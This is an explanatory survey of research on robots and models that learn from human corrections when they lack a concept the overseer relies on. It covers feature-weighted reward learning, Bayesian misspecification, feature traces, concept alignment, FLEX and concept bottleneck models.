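# When human feedback relies on concepts a model does not represent

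## What it means for a model to lack a concept its overseer uses

Many AI systems learn what to do partly from human feedback. A person ranks two chatbot answers or pushes a robot's arm, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that its behaviour fits the feedback better. The *overseer* is whoever gives the feedback, usually a person but sometimes another AI system. Overseers base their corrections on *concepts*, which are distinctions that sort situations, such as whether a vase is fragile, whether an answer is honest, or whether a cup is too close to a laptop. The algorithm receives only the ranking or the push, so it has to account for the feedback using distinctions the system already has. If fragility is not one of them, a correction about a fragile vase still changes the system, but in a way the overseer did not intend.

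Roboticists have worked on this problem most directly, because a robot's concepts are often few enough to list. Their terms also apply to large neural networks, but nobody specified the concepts those networks use, and identifying them is itself a research problem.

### Features, weights and hypotheses

A model computes its output from a *representation*, its internal encoding of an input. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot carrying a coffee mug. The robot's representation might include the efficiency of the movement, the orientation of the mug and the mug's distance from the user's possessions. Each of these is a *feature*, a quantity the model can compute from a situation and use. Engineers can write features by hand, as formulas over positions and speeds, or a neural network can learn them from data.

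*Reward learning* is the attempt to infer from a person's behaviour or feedback what that person wants. A common version assumes that the person scores each outcome by a weighted sum:

reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

Here the φs are the features and the θs are weights that set how much each feature counts. The learner has the features from the start and infers only the weights. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot carrying coffee, where the weights determine whether keeping the cup upright takes priority over moving closer to the table. Many papers use a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.

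The *hypothesis space* is the set of possible goals or rules among which the learner can choose. With two features, each hypothesis is a pair of weights, and no pair can take fragility into account unless one of the features relates to it. A *missing concept* is a distinction the overseer uses that no hypothesis available to the model can express. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give one example in which a user guides a robot to handle delicate objects with care, but the robot has no model of what makes an object delicate. They stress that handwritten features are not the source of the problem, since any model could fail to capture the motive behind some human action.

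Designers give a robot a small feature space mostly because people give it so little feedback. A robot that learns on the job may get only a handful of corrections, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives this as the reason for restricting the reward hypotheses to a few dimensions rather than learning from raw observations. Raw camera images would in theory contain everything the person can see, if the sensors are good enough, but Bobu and colleagues say that learning a reward from them that works in new rooms would take a massive amount of diverse data. Designers therefore pick a short list of features, and they still usually assume that the list is right. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) starts from a known set of features and warns that in continuous environments the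 recovered reward is "only as good as the chosen basis".

Problems arise when the list is wrong, because the person's feedback is based on the person's representation, but the robot interprets it as though it were based on the robot's own.

### A push away from a laptop

The scene and numbers that follow are invented, but the update rule is real. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), derived it for robots that people correct by pushing. It comes from balancing two demands. The new weights should make the path the person pushed towards cheap compared with the path the robot had planned, and they should not stray far from the old weights. In the form for costs, which Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use, the result is

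new weights = old weights − α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

where α is a step size. Take α to be 0.1.

A robot carries a cup of coffee across a desk. It chooses paths that minimize a weighted sum of height and length, with both weights initially 1. Its planned path has height 2 and length 10, and crosses a laptop. A person at the desk doesn't want coffee spilled on the laptop, so she pushes the arm onto a path that avoids it, with height 5 and length 11. The robot lowers each weight by 0.1 times the increase in that feature. Height rose by 3, so its weight falls to 0.7, and length rose by 1, so its weight falls to 0.9. The new weights represent her as minding height much less than the old ones did, and length a little less.

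Now the robot faces a new scene with two paths. One crosses a laptop at height 5 and length 10, and the other goes around it at height 2 and length 12.5. Before the correction, the robot's cost function gave these paths 15 and 14.5, so it would have gone around. The person's correction, which pushed the cup away from a different laptop, changes the values to 12.5 and 12.65, so the robot now carries the cup over this one.

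Suppose instead that the robot had a third feature, the number of time steps the cup spends over the laptop, with a starting weight of zero. The push lowers this feature from 6 on the planned path to 0, so its weight rises to 0.6. In the new scene, the path over the laptop again spends 6 steps above it, which adds 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 to the path's cost.

| Path in the new scene | Height | Length | Steps over laptop | Cost before the push | Cost after, two features | Cost after, three features |
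|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 5 | 10 | 6 | 15 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Around it | 2 | 12.5 | 0 | 14.5 | 12.65 | 12.65 |

The same push, through the same rule, now has the effect she intended.

More pushes do not solve the two-feature robot's problem. In the original scene, the pushed path, which stays clear of the laptop, cost 4 more than the planned one before any correction, and each identical push shrinks that gap by 1. If those are the only two paths available, the robot prefers the clear path only after the fifth push. By then the weight on height is −0.5, which rewards height itself, so the robot will lift cups over bare desks too. The three-feature robot prefers the clear path after one push, when that path costs 13.4 and the planned one costs 14.

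The push in the example happened to change height and length, and real pushes also change features the person isn't trying to correct. In a study by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people each corrected a robot arm holding a cup. Even when someone was correcting a feature the robot did not represent, the features it did represent changed by amounts too large to ignore. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table, which the push also changes, so it learns to carry things closer to the table.

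### Why keeping uncertainty does not help

The rule above keeps one best guess at the weights. A more cautious learner would use Bayesian updating, which keeps a probability for every hypothesis and commits to one only as evidence comes in. It starts with a *prior*, the probabilities before any evidence. It then multiplies each probability by the one its hypothesis gave to what happened, and divides by the total so that the results sum to one. These new probabilities are the *posterior*.

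If every hypothesis predicted the evidence badly, all the products are small, but dividing by their total hides this by making them sum to one. The results show only how the hypotheses compare with each other. Bobu and colleagues make this point when they write that methods which track uncertainty reason about *which* hypothesis is correct, not about whether *any* is. The usual model of the person makes the problem worse because it treats people as noisy, so a push that fits no hypothesis can be mistaken for a clumsy push that fits one of them.

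False confidence can build quickly. Suppose a robot considers two hypotheses about a person, equally likely at first. If she likes height, she will push the arm upwards on 30 percent of trips. If she likes short paths, she will do so on 10 percent. In fact she cares about neither, and pushes upwards whenever there is a laptop underneath, which is on half of all trips. After ten trips with five upward pushes, the robot's odds are 69 to 1 that she likes height, a probability of 98.6 percent. After twenty trips with ten pushes, they are about 4,800 to 1.

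Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-probability lost by predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true distribution. In the example, the divergence is 0.087 per trip for "likes height" and 0.511 for "likes short paths". *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) gives the long-established general result behind the example: after n observations, a hypothesis's posterior probability is approximately its prior probability times exp(−n(d − d\*)), where d is its divergence and d\* is the smallest divergence among the hypotheses in the prior. The probability of every hypothesis except the closest therefore shrinks exponentially, even if the closest is far from the truth. The paper adds that the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known", because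 a hypothesis that is not in the prior can never gain probability.

"Settles on the closest wrong hypothesis" is a fair summary, except that several hypotheses can be equally close. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one, and need not converge within that set. If the two predictions above were 30 and 70 percent, equally far from the true 50, the odds between them would depend only on the difference between the number of trips with a push and the number without. A difference of six in either direction gives odds of 161 to 1. Chance will keep producing such differences in both directions, so the robot can be nearly certain of one wrong hypothesis and later nearly certain of the other. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006),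 in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the concentration result to very large hypothesis spaces, provided the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis and the space is not too complex.

An overseer cannot count on a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong to settle on the least bad one, even in a simple problem. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to data in which about half the points lay exactly at the origin and the rest scattered around a flat line. Their model wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. The flat line was the best hypothesis available and had substantial prior probability, yet the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves as data came in. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often this happens with real data.

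Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding a hypothesis for "none of the above" is not a small technical fix. It requires knowing how probable the data are if every stated hypothesis is false, and the choice of that probability has large effects on everything else. They recommend a check outside the updating, in which one simulates data from the fitted model and sees whether they look like the real data. In the laptop case, the check works, but only well after the posterior has become misleadingly high. If the person really pushed on 30 percent of trips, five or more pushes in ten would turn up about 15 percent of the time, which is too often to raise suspicion, yet by then the posterior has already reached 98.6 percent. Fifty or more in a hundred would turn up less than once in ten thousand.

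### Four reasons a correction can miss

When a person corrects a robot and the robot learns something other than what the person intended, the robot may lack a concept the person is using. There are at least three other possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The concept may be absent, as in the two-feature laptop example. No choice of weights on height and length can express "keep away from the laptop", so the hypothesis space has to grow, either because somebody adds a feature or because the system learns one. Methods exist for detecting the gap and teaching the missing concept. A concept can be absent even when the learner has all the variables that define it. In one test in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, the true reward depended on products of pairs of variables, but the learner could only weigh the square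 of each variable, so it could not represent those products.

The model may instead encode the concept in other terms. Suppose the person cares about the gap between the cup and a shelf 20 units above the desk. The robot has no "gap" feature, but the gap is just 20 minus the height, so the robot can capture the preference with a larger weight on height, which it can learn from ordinary pushes. Bobu and colleagues say that the robot's representation captures the person's if some function approximately converts the robot's into the person's in every situation. They ask for a simple function, linear in their formula, because a complicated one could take many human labels to learn. Whether a concept counts as "absent" or "in other terms" therefore depends partly on the learner. A camera image contains the laptop, in a sense, but a learner that can only weigh height and length cannot extract it.

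The model may also encode the concept but not use it. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect on behaviour, so from the outside the robot looks just like one that lacks the feature. Bajcsy and colleagues ran a real version of the laptop scene with ten participants. The robot began with the wrong objective and carried a cup over a laptop, and the participants had to push it clear. But its objective already included a feature for the task, since the experimenters assumed the relevant features were given. The pushes worked, and across this task and two others, people used less force and took less time than with a robot that gave way when pushed and then went back to its old path.

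Finally, the model may have the concept and use it, but the feedback may not single it out. The three-feature robot learned about the laptop from the push, but its weights on height and length also fell, to 0.7 and 0.9. On a desk with no laptop, it would now choose a path of height 5 and length 10 over one of height 2 and length 12.5. Before the push, it would have chosen the lower path. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning and attribute it to the difficulty of pushing an arm with many joints so that only one feature changes. Their remedy is to update only the feature that the person most likely meant. If the three-feature robot updates only the feature that changed most, its weights become 1, 1 and 0.6, which removes the side effect.

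The same remedy does not help when the concept is absent. In the two-feature robot, it changes only the weight on height, to 0.7. The path over the second laptop then has a cost of 13.5, compared with 13.9 for the path around it, so the robot still carries the cup over the laptop.

Demonstrations can fall short in the same way as pushes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with features that a robot represents but that people's demonstrations leave unclear, perhaps because the demonstrator was attending to something else. Features that people consistently optimise vary little between demonstrations, while neglected ones vary widely, so the robot can identify the neglected features and ask for demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same distinction to sort earlier research, separating methods that flag input the robot's hypothesis space cannot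 account for from methods that look for features the teaching covered poorly. Better questions help with poor coverage, but they cannot by themselves add a feature that the robot lacks.

The cases are hard to distinguish using a single correction. Bobu and colleagues point out that input from outside the hypothesis space can look like slightly noisy input from inside it, and that this happens more as the space grows more expressive. It may take many varied corrections to reveal that no single hypothesis fits them all, even though each correction fits some hypothesis.

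In all four cases the overseer has the distinction, and the cases differ in what the model can do with it. In the *reverse case*, the model has a distinction that the overseer lacks. Suppose the sensors in the robot's gripper detect a hairline crack in the cup that the person cannot see. She will give the same feedback whether the cup is cracked or sound, so her feedback cannot settle how the robot should treat cracked cups. Enlarging the model's hypothesis space does not help and may add to the number of things she cannot judge. A robot that tracks something irrelevant, such as the distance to a bowl nobody cares about, is not an example of the reverse case, because the person knows what a bowl is and can tell the robot to ignore it.

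## The case for teaching the missing concept before the reward

Andreea Bobu, Anca Dragan and their colleagues, who began this work at the University of California, Berkeley, think that a robot that lacks the concept behind a person's correction should notice this and ask the person to teach it the concept before working out how much the person cares about it. They assume that designers cannot list in advance everything users will care about. The programmer of a household robot, for example, does not know which belongings its owners will worry about, or why.

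A designer could instead let the robot keep enlarging its hypothesis space as data come in, but Bobu and colleagues warn that the robot may then tailor that space to the last few things it saw. They want the robot to "understand when it cannot understand the input".

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

To notice that a person is doing something it cannot explain, a robot needs some expectation of what people do. Bobu and colleagues use the *noisily rational* model, in which people usually choose cheap paths but sometimes choose worse ones:

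P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the path under θ) / (the sum of the same expression over all possible paths)

As before, θ stands for the weights on the features. The number β sets how closely the person's behaviour follows those weights. At β = 0, every path is equally likely. When β is large, she almost always takes the path that is best under θ. Most reward learning methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it jointly with the weights, and call it *situational confidence* because it measures how well the robot's hypotheses explain what the person did.

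A small invented case shows how this works. A robot represents height and length, and considers two hypotheses: the person wants low paths, or she wants short ones. It also considers two values of β, 0 and 1, and starts with all four combinations equally likely. She can guide the arm along one of four paths:

- low and long (height 1, length 4)
- high and short (height 4, length 1)
- middling (height 2, length 2)
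- high and long (height 4, length 4)

Suppose she takes the low, long path. At β = 1, someone who wants low paths would choose it with probability 0.68, and someone who wants short paths with probability 0.03. At β = 0, the probability is 0.25 whatever she wants. Now suppose she takes the high, long path to keep hot coffee away from her body, and the robot has no feature for that distance. At β = 1, the probability of that path is only 0.03 under both hypotheses.

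| What she wants | β | Probability after the low, long path | Probability after the high, long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low paths | 1 | 56.1% | 6.0% |
| Low paths | 0 | 20.6% | 44.0% |
| Short paths | 1 | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Short paths | 0 | 20.6% | 44.0% |

After the low, long path, the robot can explain her choice well by assuming she wants low paths and is acting on that preference, so a low β under "short paths" only counts against that hypothesis. After the high, long path, β = 0 is about seven times as probable as β = 1 whichever preference the robot assumes, and after three such paths it is about 400 times as probable. A low β under every hypothesis is the sign of a missing feature. A robot with β fixed at 1 would also have stayed undecided between low and short paths, but it could not have distinguished a path that fits both hypotheses equally well from one that fits neither.

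In the full version, the robot raises a flag if the most probable β falls below a threshold for every setting of the weights. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so β is meaningful only once the overall size of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length one.

They leave open how the robot should respond to the flag. A robot carrying something with a person might stop and ask what she meant, while one doing a chore near her might ignore the correction and continue.

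### Tests with people and a real arm

To test detection, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a seven-jointed robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table with a laptop on it. The robot represented three features: movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. It compared 19 settings of the feature weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

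When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. The other two passed too close to the laptop and lowered the most probable β for all 12 together to about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When participants tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low under every setting of the weights, and pooling the demonstrations lowered it further.

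The robot failed to detect the missing feature when a feature it already knew happened to track it. The experimenters again asked people to protect their bodies, but changed where the demonstrations started. Some of the resulting paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and from these the robot concluded with high confidence that people wanted to avoid the laptop. In the invented case, the same thing would happen if the low, long path were the one that kept the coffee away from her. The robot would conclude that she wanted low paths and would not detect that a concept was missing. Other participants ignored the laptop, and their paths did produce low confidence, so varied demonstrations helped.

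The robot can also lose confidence when no feature is missing. Its table feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to the tabletop at once and moved it along the surface, but most people lowered it gradually. As a result, the robot could not draw a clear conclusion from a single demonstration, though it could from all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

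Pushes need a faster method, because the full calculation takes too long while someone is holding the arm. The robot instead computes the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the real one. If the person pushed much harder than that, most of her effort probably went into something the robot does not represent. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in a push and λ is how much people mind the effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring the arm nearer the table, so it gives a high β. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the arm a little gives a low one. The robot then applies the weight update from the laptop example, but multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the probability that its features explain the push. At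 0 the weights stay as they were.

Bobu and colleagues calibrated this on recorded pushes from 12 more people. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). In a further study, 12 participants corrected the robot live while it carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its paths significantly closer to the intended ones than learning from every push did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods performed alike. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not rate it any higher on doing the task the way they wanted, as one would expect when a robot disregards a correction instead of following it.

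These tests used at most three features. In a richer hypothesis space, a missing concept is easier to mistake for noise, so β can stay high and the robot can fail to detect that anything is missing. The evidence for detection therefore applies mainly to robots with few features.

### Asking for the feature

Ignoring a correction limits the damage but teaches the robot nothing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) has the robot ask for *feature traces* when β falls below the threshold. A feature trace is a movement that starts where the missing feature is strong and ends where it is weak, with the feature decreasing throughout. To teach "near the laptop", a person places the gripper over the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this a few times, in different directions and from different heights.

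The robot uses the traces to train a small neural network, φ, that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. Training treats each pair of states as a comparison, with

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

For every pair in which s came earlier on a trace than s′, the *monotonicity loss* is the negative logarithm of this probability, so training lowers the loss by giving earlier states higher values. Because the model is probabilistic, it can tolerate a shaky movement that briefly goes the wrong way. A single trace of 39 states, about the average length in the experiments, provides 741 pairs to compare.

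Those pairs order the states within each trace but do not put different traces on a common scale. A second part of the loss therefore pushes all starting states towards equal values, and does the same for all end states. For features where "fully present" and "fully absent" are hard to act out, the person can also rate the two ends of a trace from 0 to 10.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates its weights again from the correction it could not explain. Bobu and colleagues' implementation changes only the weight of the feature that the correction altered most, which after teaching is the new one. The robot ends up like the three-feature robot in the laptop example, except that a user supplied the third feature.

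This procedure teaches what the distinction is separately from how much it matters, whereas a demonstration of the whole task has to convey both at once. A demonstration also shows mostly good behaviour, so it contains little about the states to avoid. A trace for the laptop starts in one of those states, directly above the laptop.

#### How well people could teach features

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on the real arm, with someone who knew the algorithm giving the traces:

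- distance from the table
- keeping the cup upright
- horizontal distance from a laptop, up to 0.3 metres
- the same laptop feature, with the laptop moved to a new place for the test
- distance from a person, with more room required in front than at the sides
- avoiding two objects and, to a lesser extent, the space between them

The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They measured error as the mean squared error divided by that of an untrained network, so 1 means no better than chance. With the most data, errors were far below 1, and for most features they fell as the number of traces grew. The space between two objects was the hardest feature to learn, and the network captured its rough shape but missed the detail.

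Bobu and colleagues mainly compared Feature Expansive Reward Learning with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to infer a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. The neural network was also given the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, compared with 39 for the traces. Feature Expansive Reward Learning still came closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations, and planning with its rewards produced better paths. Its error kept falling with more data, while the error of deep inverse reinforcement learning showed no such trend. The test suited Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, as the true reward was here. Bobu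 and colleagues also say that the gap might close with many more demonstrations.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three of the features, using ten traces for each, in a simulator because of the pandemic. Their features had much lower error than untrained networks and did not differ significantly from features taught by experts (p = 0.096), though with so few people this is weak evidence that the two are equal. Rewards built on their features still beat deep inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach. The study therefore shows that such people can teach a concept once they know it is missing, but does not test whether they can identify the missing concept after a correction fails. Bobu and colleagues also did not report how often the β threshold switched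 the robot into teaching mode at the right moment.

### Rane's argument that concepts come before values

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) support a similar ordering for a different reason. They argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a machine has to get the concepts right to get the values right. In their example, a pedestrian is standing in a bike lane, and an observer who assumes that she knows what the lane is for might infer that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

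Their term for a person's simplified picture of a situation is a *construal*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of what each action leads to, and infers only the reward R. Rane and colleagues infer the reward and the construal T̃ together:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The right-hand side is high when someone with that reward and construal would probably have taken the path. A person who walks away from the only open door may dislike what is behind it or may think it is locked. The joint model can account for both explanations.

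They also give a bound on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

T is how the world really works, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The mismatch ranges from 0, when the construal correctly predicts the results of every action, to 2, when what it predicts for some action never happens. With a largest reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the loss is at most 9 if γ is 0.9 and at most 990 if γ is 0.99.

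The bound can exceed the largest possible loss, although Rane and colleagues call it tight. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, every policy's return lies between −100 and 100, so two policies can differ by at most 200. The bound allows a misunderstanding to cause a very large loss but does not establish that it will, and Rane and colleagues turn to simulations for that evidence.

In the simulations, a demonstrator walks through a grid containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blocks. Some squares in the blocks are open "notches" that she could walk through, but she may think the blocks are solid. In the hardest scenario, she prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. She reaches pink in only one of three grids. In the other two, the only way to pink is through a notch, so she settles for yellow. The standard learner confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the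 joint learner correctly inferred that she preferred pink. The two learners did about equally well in the other scenarios.

Rane and colleagues also showed these paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hardest scenario, 70 percent answered correctly, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three. Across the four scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and 0.76 with the standard one, though four points are very few for a correlation. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches, so the study shows that people take this possibility into account when told about it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

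This is the reverse case, because the demonstrator lacks a distinction that the observer has. She sees solid blocks where the observer sees notches. The standard learner has no hypothesis in which she fails to see the notches. It already has the concept of a notch, so the experimenters only had to add a hypothesis about her. They supplied both possible construals by hand, which they say would be inadequate in real settings with countless features. The results support the claim that wrong assumptions about someone's concepts can lead a machine to infer the wrong values, but they are not evidence that an overseer can teach a machine a concept it lacks.

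### New features and supplied candidates in 2026

Robot research in 2026 offers several ways to correct a robot's understanding of a task, but only some add a feature. Others choose among features that someone has already supplied.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, a system that adds missing features in response to typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's current features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code that computes it. It can also broaden a feature, for instance from laptops to all electronics, and drop features that no longer matter. The person doesn't have to provide traces, but the robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

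The extra operations improved FLEX's results. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 the best, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 across seven navigation scenarios. An earlier method that could only add features matched it when the robot needed only one new feature, but scored 0.69 to FLEX's 0.99 when the scenario required all three kinds of edit. In longer sequences of corrections with a simulated arm, the add-only method got worse as it accumulated irrelevant features. The 12 participants in a user study rated FLEX above both comparison methods at understanding what they meant.

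FLEX adds a feature to the robot's list, but the concept comes from a language model that already has it. The person only has to mention laptops, and the language model supplies what a laptop is and which other objects resemble it. The system works less well where the language model lacks that background knowledge, for example with personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also works only for features that people can put into words.

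*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) extends feature traces by letting a person move objects in a virtual scene while the robot's motion stays the same. If she moves only the laptop, her correction must be about the laptop, whereas a push on the robot's arm changes several features at once. Scene edits can also express preferences that no movement of the robot can show about how objects relate to each other, such as keeping a cup on the table away from a laptop.

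In one test, the models had to learn a feature that depended on a laptop but not on the cup next to it. From robot traces, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them learned to avoid the area around both objects. From traces in which the laptop moved, one of the new models learned something close to the true feature, while two others learned to avoid too wide an area. The original Feature Expansive Reward Learning network could not connect the feature to the laptop. The new models do add a feature, but they build it from information that the designers supply by hand, including each object's type and labels such as "open", "fragile" or "hot". A robot without the "fragile" label would still need a way to acquire it. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have yet to run a user study.

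The targeted explanations in *Robots That Know What to Ask* don't add new features, because the robot asks only about features it was already given and that earlier demonstrations left unclear. In a study on a real robot arm, 12 participants gave demonstrations under three conditions, in which the robot named the unclear feature, first showed them its current behaviour, or gave no guidance. Naming the feature improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the other conditions made it slightly worse. The gain depended on the learner treating the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the named feature. Without that weighting, naming the feature also made the reward worse. When the same weighting was used in every condition, the differences were no longer significant.

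*Asking Smarter Questions* keeps the candidate set but replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two paths. The robot discards what it had inferred about the unclear features and asks questions that separate them. In simulation, this improved the reward by 13 percent over standard questioning after five questions, and by up to 30.8 percent in one configuration. In a study with 12 people, both the revised starting beliefs and the explanations helped. For that study, the experimenters gave the robot the correct list of unclear features. In simulation, the robot had to work out the list itself, and it sometimes discarded good information about a feature the demonstrations had already made clear.

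### What the person must know and show

Teaching a concept demands more of the overseer than correcting a mistake, because she has to recognise which distinction the robot lacks and then find a way to show it. Bobu and colleagues assume that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what she was correcting. That is plausible when the correction concerns a laptop, but they concede that a feature such as comfort might be too abstract to teach with traces, and that hard limits, where a feature jumps instead of changing gradually, might be cumbersome to teach.

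*Robots That Know What to Ask* provides some evidence on the first part. Participants knew all four goals of the task, but they often misidentified the feature the robot had trouble with when it only showed them its current behaviour. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the right one. A robot that lacks the concept can't name it. It can report that it did not understand the correction, but the person has to work out which concept is missing.

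Even when a person knows exactly what to teach, the network may learn something else from her traces. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the full description of the arm and the objects could include 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network often learned accidental patterns among them. The researchers cut the list to 36, but training on positions and orientations together was still so hard that they used only one or the other for each feature in their main results. An automatic method for choosing between the two was right about 85 percent of the time, but made learning worse when it was wrong. For the space between two objects, the learned feature captured the missing detail once the network was given only the nine relevant numbers.

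More varied traces could in principle break the accidental patterns, but they would take the person more work. Otherwise somebody has to decide which raw inputs are relevant to a concept before the robot has learned it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the user. For the laptop, she would have to tell it that position matters and orientation doesn't. This is again a judgement about features, which the method was meant to spare the designer.

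## The case for building the overseer's concepts into the model

Teaching a concept after a correction has failed leaves the hardest part to the user, who has to work out what the robot is missing. Designers could instead ask experts for their concepts beforehand and train the model to use them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this approach its standard form. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a value for each concept on a human-written list, then computes its answer from those values alone. Researchers had built similar systems by 2009, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the input soon became more accurate.

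### From input to concepts to answer

One of Koh and colleagues' models grades arthritis in knee X-rays. Its first part takes the image and predicts values for ten concepts, such as how far the joint space has narrowed and how large the bone spurs are. Its second part turns those values into a grade without receiving the image. Training requires X-rays that people have labelled with all ten concepts and the grade, but afterwards the model needs only the image.

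The two parts can learn in three ways:

- In *independent* training, the first part learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns to predict the answer from their true values. In use, the second part has to work with the first part's predictions, which it never saw in training.
- In *sequential* training, the first part learns first, and the second part then learns from its predictions, errors included.
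- In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, a concept's value can drift away from its labelled meaning whenever that improves the answer.

Koh and colleagues compared these with an ordinary network on 36,369 knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The bird photographs had labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour.

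| Training | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square, grades 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the X-rays, but it reduced performance on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Arthritis grading suits the method unusually well because radiologists use those ten concepts directly when they assign the grade.

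### A named place for each correction

Suppose a radiologist sees that the model has misidentified a flaw in the image as a bone spur. She sets "bone spur" to zero, and the second part recomputes the grade. This correction is called an *intervention*. Unlike a push on a robot's arm, an intervention changes one named value and leaves the rest alone, so the model doesn't have to infer what the person meant.

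An ordinary network has no concept predictions that a person can correct directly. Koh and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read a concept from a network's internal activations. On the bird images, the probes were wrong about 9 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck model's own concept predictions. Even with an accurate probe, a person would not know how to change the activations so that only that concept changed.

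Koh and colleagues tested interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones, as a perfect expert would. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models did best once every concept was corrected, because their second part had learned from true values. In one jointly trained model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's concepts no longer matched the labeled ones. Corrections also improved the bird results, but Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

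Real users benefit less reliably. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 people in total, using models with six concepts each. In the first, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76 percent of the time unaided, 81 percent when they saw the model's answer, and 83 percent when they also saw its concepts. Letting them change the concepts did not improve accuracy further. Seeing the concepts helped most on emails the model had misclassified, raising accuracy from 55 percent to 68. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that the models help more than the model's answer alone only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and use the controls.

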